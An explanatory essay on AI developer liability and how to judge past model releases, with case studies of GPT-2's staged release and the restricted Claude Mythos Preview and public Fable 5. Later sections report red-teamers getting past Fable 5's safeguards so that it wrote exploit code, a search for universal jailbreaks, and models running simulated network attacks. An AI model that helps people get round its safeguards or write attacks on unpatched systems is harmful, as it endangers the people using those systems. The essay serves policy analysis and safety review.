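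A June 2026 draft bill by Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would restrict state laws rather than lawsuits. The bill would require large developers to address catastrophic risks but stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a provision could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

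In October 2026, all of these were still bills, drafts or negotiations. The administration favored relying on existing liability law, but Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether it is strong enough, because courts have few precedents on who should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

### Objections and replies

#### Developers might withhold useful models

Making developers pay for harm can deter releases that do more good than harm, because developers don't collect all the benefits. Suppose a release would earn its developer $10 million, give users another $20 million in value they don't pay for, and cause $15 million in harm. Society would gain $15 million overall, but a developer that had to cover the harm would lose $5 million, so it doesn't release the model.

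A developer that sells access can respond to liability by charging more, since users would still benefit at the higher price, but a developer that gives away open weights can't. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which lets a court consider benefits to other people when deciding whether a release was reasonable.

Ball makes a broader version of the objection, pointing out that software grew with little exposure to lawsuits and that rocket launches and COVID vaccines had legal protection. Ball suggests shielding developers that meet agreed standards, or letting developers and customers divide the risk by contract. A reader replied that contracts don't help injured people who never signed one. If the law doesn't make a careless developer pay, the victim bears a loss that the developer could have prevented much more easily.

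#### Small and open-weight developers might be unable to pay

If three developers split a $36 million loss equally, each owes $12 million. A large company could pay that easily, but a university laboratory could go bankrupt. Open-weight developers also can't lower their insurance premiums by monitoring misuse. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that they strengthen defenses and transparency, while Dario Amodei thinks they are more likely to do the opposite.

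Revenue thresholds like California's protect small developers, but a developer's revenue doesn't affect whether people misuse its model. If a small laboratory publishes the best freely available hacking model, a revenue threshold could exempt the release that matters most. A threshold based on what a model can do would be better. Exempting all open weights would be even worse than a revenue threshold, because it would reward developers for choosing a form of release that can't be reversed or traced by victims.

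Developers abroad create a similar gap. If B is outside the country and ignores the fund, either A and C pay B's share or some victims go uncompensated. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, but that would have little effect on a company whose model weights are already on thousands of computers.

#### Careful developers would pay for other people's misuse

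Fraudsters cause these losses on purpose, so it can seem unfair to charge companies that tried to stop them. A fund can partly answer this objection by recovering money from any fraudsters the police catch, as the Motor Insurers' Bureau can from drivers it later identifies. Somebody still has to bear the remaining losses, and developers, unlike a defrauded pensioner, at least earn money from the technology and can make it safer.

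Making careful developers pay for careless ones is harder to justify. If A tests its model thoroughly and B doesn't, they still pay the same amount under equal shares. The fund could give discounts for safeguards that independent testers have checked and charge extra for breaches of release procedures. For example, a 30% discount would cut A's equal share from 1,200 units to 840, and B and C would each pay 180 more. The fund would then need reliable information about safeguards, but regulators and auditors can inspect them before a release, when there is still time to fix them.

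## Judging a past release decision

Company boards, regulators and journalists often want to know whether a past release was a good decision, even when nobody is asking for compensation. They need to know whether the developer chose sensibly given what it could have known, and how much harm its choice caused or prevented. A review has to assess these separately because a developer can do well on one and badly on the other.

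### Reviewing a decision in five steps

1. Fix the date on which the developer committed itself. A staged or restricted release involves several decisions, each with its own date.
2. Recover what the developer knew and expected on that date, including test results, staff warnings, rivals' progress and its own forecasts. The reviewer should add anything it could easily have found out. Otherwise a developer that ran no tests would benefit from its ignorance.
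3. List the options it had, including any that it never discussed.
4. Judge the reasoning on that evidence alone.
5. Estimate separately what happened because of the choice, using everything that anyone has learned since.

Suppose developer A's release would pay for bank security that prevents 250 incidents. On the release date, A's staff think there is an 80% chance that B will follow after one month and a 20% chance that B will take four months. They therefore expect the release to cause 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 400 = 160 incidents on average. This is fewer than the 250 it would prevent, so A releases the model.

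B then takes four months. A's release causes 400 incidents and prevents 250, leaving 150 more victims than if A had never released. The decision was still good if the forecast was reasonable, because an outcome with a 20% chance will sometimes happen. But if A's staff had seen and ignored a report that B's launch had slipped by three months, the decision was careless. The outcome is the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs A's records to tell which one occurred.

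One result is weak evidence of whether 20% was the right figure. If a company has made 50 such forecasts, a reviewer can check whether about a fifth of the events it rated at 20% happened.

### Hindsight bias and moral luck

People find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

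In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski ran an experiment about a decision more like a release. They asked one group whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about a quarter said yes. They told another group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed. More than half of that group thought the city had been negligent, although both groups had the same evidence about the risk. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

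Reviewers of AI releases can reduce hindsight bias a little by giving outside experts a file that contains nothing from after the decision date. This doesn't work for famous releases, because the experts already know what happened. They can still write down how they would have explained the opposite result, which tends to make the actual one seem less inevitable.

Moral luck is a related problem that remains even if everyone remembers the odds correctly. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver might be just as negligent but have no child run in front of him. Most people blame the first driver more, although the only difference between them was outside their control.

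If two drivers are equally careless and only one kills a child, a review should judge their carelessness equally. The result still matters morally, because the driver who killed the child ought to do something for the family that the other driver has no reason to do. Likewise, a developer whose sensible release ended badly might owe help to the people it harmed.

There is also a practical argument for giving results some weight. A company can write a persuasive memo to justify a decision it has already made for other reasons, but it can't as easily fake the number of frauds that follow. A bad result is therefore a good reason to examine the company's reasoning more closely, especially if the records are sparse.

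### Records that make a review possible

The most useful records are those a developer makes before it knows the result. They include dated tests, forecasts with probabilities, the options it rejected, objections from staff, and the evidence that would have changed its decision. In August 2019, for example, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the largest version of GPT-2 within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of a smaller version could change the plan. A reviewer can check whether either happened.

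Developers don't have to publish everything at once to prove later what they knew. When Anthropic finds software flaws that are still dangerous to reveal, it first publishes a hash of each finding, which is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the original text. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the earlier one. A developer could do the same with its forecasts of rivals' launches, which it may not want those rivals to read.

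After a release, the reviewer also needs usage logs and misuse reports, which a developer may delete long before anyone asks for them.

A reviewer cannot observe what would have happened if the developer had chosen differently, and has to infer it from rivals' launches, the speed of repairs and the behavior of people who had access. This is especially difficult when a precaution seems to have worked. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999. Few systems failed on January 1, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or whether none would have occurred without them.

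### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, on February 14, 2019. It published a paper and the smallest version, and released larger versions over the following nine months. The table shows how convincing people found GPT-2's text, on a 10-point scale, in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | Credibility score |
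|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 20 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

#### The decision in February

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. According to Synced (2019), these fears led it to take the unusual step of withholding the code and training data as well. OpenAI had little evidence about misuse either way, since nobody outside the company had used a model this good. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

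OpenAI could also have published everything, published only the paper, or shared the full model with selected researchers, but each option had a drawback. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists benefits such as help with prose, poetry and programming, and the study of bias in datasets. Waiting would delay those benefits, but OpenAI could still publish the weights later, and publishing them was irreversible.

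On that evidence, a staged release was a reasonable choice, though some of the criticism was fair. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual approach but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted," according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI was also vague about who would use the extra time to prepare, and how. It published enough about its method for others to start copying the model immediately.

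#### What the delay achieved

On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone who could use their copy waited 189 days after OpenAI's announcement for a full-sized model, instead of the 264 days OpenAI took to release its own.

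The delay might have been shorter still. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a version and would publish it, but he decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. The staged release therefore seems to have slowed at least one rival, an effect that counting the days between launches would not show.

For the most part, holding back the full model during the last stage made very little difference. Anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version from August 20, and its text scored only 0.19 points lower than the full model's. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

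OpenAI also reported that, by November, its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that extremists could do the same, but it wasn't evidence that any had. OpenAI saw people discussing spam and phishing but found no code, instructions or actual cases, and concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

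That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and the people Weiss tested could not tell them from real ones. Weiss was demonstrating a danger and had the comments removed, but someone with worse motives might not have disclosed that the comments were fake.

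The staged release probably prevented very little harm. The freely available versions led to few known cases of harm, and the full version was only somewhat more capable.

#### What later models show about the original worry

Calling OpenAI's fears silly because GPT-2's text now looks clumsy is hindsight bias. In February 2019, people could compare GPT-2 only with earlier models, whose text was even clumsier.

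The kind of misuse that was feared did occur with later models. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It said none of the five had gained a much larger audience by doing so. Because these operations used far better models through a convenient service five years later, they don't show that propagandists would have found GPT-2 worth using in 2019, or that a nine-month wait left anyone better prepared for 2024.

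### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made two decisions about its Mythos models that deserve separate reviews. On April 7, 2026, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the general public.

#### The decision in April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities by April 7, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One vulnerability in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected it would "not be long" before other models could do the same, and that some of their developers might not be careful.

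There was good evidence for that forecast. A month earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Models in general were improving quickly. The top score on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

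Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing. It could instead have sold the model to everyone with its existing safeguards, kept it in-house, or used it privately and told software makers what it found. Glasswing's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the program later grew by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

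This was a sensible choice on the evidence. Anthropic did not yet trust its safeguards, defenders could start work immediately, and Anthropic could still widen access later. The company also left an unusually good record. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

The main gap in Anthropic's public reasoning was how long its head start would last. It predicted that rivals would catch up soon but gave no date or probability. It also warned that defending the world's software "might take years." Software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, so most repairs would come too late if a rival was likely within one or two months. A forecast with numbers would have made it easier to judge whether to concentrate on fewer, more dangerous flaws.

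#### How quickly a rival arrived

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. According to The Decoder, it completed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also completed a full simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the same network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The second result is more interesting because, if the two models were equally good at the first network, chance alone would put Mythos at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacker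 started with a foothold inside, so neither result shows how the models would do against a company that was actively defending itself.

Anthropic therefore had a lead of a few weeks on short tasks and perhaps a longer one on complete attacks.

#### What defenders fixed

Open-source software offers the best evidence because Anthropic publishes a running count of reports and patches. The figures for May 22, 18 days before Fable 5 came out, are quoted on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list. The later figures are from Anthropic (2026).

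| Open-source vulnerabilities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported vulnerabilities fixed | 6% | 12% |

In the interval before the public release, open-source projects fixed only about a hundred of these flaws. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check each one, report it and write a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

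Companies that were fixing their own software moved faster. Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox were more than ten times the number of flaws it had found with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks issued a release with over five times the usual number of patches. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so. Anthropic did not report how many they had fixed, and outsiders can't count fixes that a company doesn't disclose.

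A patch protects only the people who install it. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Once a patch reveals where a flaw was, anyone with a comparable model could attack computers that haven't been patched.

#### The critics' case

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck suspects that Glasswing was partly marketing. By November, the company had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. Anthropic had added just 15 of those fixes since early September, while adding almost 12,000 candidates. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, adds that Anthropic hadn't updated the ledger between May 22 and the beginning of September.

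KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared these claims with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism partly justified. The 217 figure is correct, but it leaves out fixes that maintainers released and the ledger didn't mark, which bring the total to 629. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to the roughly 17% that outside firms had reviewed, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its own product.

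Maintainers have the strongest complaint, which is that false alarms waste their time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos in May. After hours of checking, only one turned out to be real, and it was minor. According to VulnCheck, curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, judged six to be minor and had yet to assess the other nine. A count of fixed flaws doesn't include this drawback of the project.

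VulnCheck's argument that the danger was exaggerated is less convincing. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. That might mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, but we would expect the same result if defenders had fixed them in time.

#### Pointless or merely short?

Lending Mythos to Mozilla, rather than keeping it in-house, explains most of the 271 Firefox repairs. But Mozilla could also have made them if the model had been released to everyone on April 7. Compared with that public release, the restriction added only the chance to finish the repairs before attackers could use the same model to find the same flaws.

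Some repairs would have happened without Mythos. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were fixing their own code, so the comparison with volunteers is unfair, but it suggests that defenders often needed people and time more than a better model.

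After GPT-5.5 arrived, the restriction on Mythos would have been pointless only if everyone who wanted to misuse Mythos could have used GPT-5.5 instead. OpenAI also limited unrestricted access to vetted users, so probably only people who could get around its safeguards could have switched.

Suppose that an unprotected public release of Mythos would have led to 100 additional break-ins a month, that GPT-5.5 arrived after one month, and that 30% of the culprits could bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured any of them. Over the two months until Fable 5, restricting Mythos would have prevented 170 break-ins, 100 in the first month and 70 in the second. It would have prevented 200 if there had been no rival model, and 100 if anyone could have misused the rival. On assumptions like these, GPT-5.5 reduced the benefit of the restriction but did not eliminate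 it.

Fable 5's filters kept the restriction on hacking in place for the public after June 9, and in October Anthropic was still vetting security professionals before giving them fuller access. Only the wait for the model's other abilities, such as programming and scientific research, ended after 63 days.

#### The decision in June

On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos, but it released one 18 days later. Anthropic says that it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, and that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. But it disclosed that AISI had made progress toward one in a brief test. A reviewer would want to see the internal test results from those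 18 days to find out whether the safeguards had improved that much or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the suspension that took both models offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting a vulnerability. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

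It would be a mistake to judge the June release by the suspension, because Anthropic could not have known that the order was coming. The later decision to lift the controls doesn't prove that the safeguards were adequate either. Anthropic expected someone to find a way past them, and warned at launch that it was probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak. Whether it was right to release the model therefore depends on how much damage it thought a jailbreak could do before it was caught. Anthropic's comparison with other models suggests that this particular jailbreak could do very little.

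### Judging one act and judging a rule

Holding back a model can prevent much more harm if every developer does it than if only one does. Suppose the rule is to wait 12 months after a model is ready before releasing it to the public. If only A follows the rule, this still prevents only 400 incidents. If all three developers follow it, nobody offers the capability until month 12, which prevents 1,200. Legitimate users also lose more, because they wait 12 months instead of 4. If B breaks the rule in month 4, the other 800 incidents still happen.

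Anthropic's restriction, judged as a single act, could help only until OpenAI caught up. It did better when judged as an example of a rule, because OpenAI was also reserving its most dangerous capabilities for vetted users. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI and how much both companies were responding to the same danger.

GPT-2's staged release also looks different when judged as part of a general rule for releasing models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The practice spread to at least one other lab when the Allen Institute adopted a staged release for its own language model, Grover.

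A rule can be worth following even if it is unnecessary in most cases. Suppose developers delay 20 models that might be dangerous, and each delay does the public as much harm as 10 incidents would. One of the models would have caused 400 incidents and the others none, but nobody could have known in advance which one it was. Together, the delays do as much harm as 200 incidents and prevent 400. Someone who reviews the decisions one at a time, knowing how each turned out, will call 19 of them mistakes.

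Etzioni's complaint about fanfare matters more when judging a general rule than when judging a single release. If 19 out of 20 dramatic warnings come to nothing, people may well ignore the twentieth. A developer that delays a model as a precaution should therefore tell the public roughly how likely it thinks the harm is, even if its estimate is only 5%.
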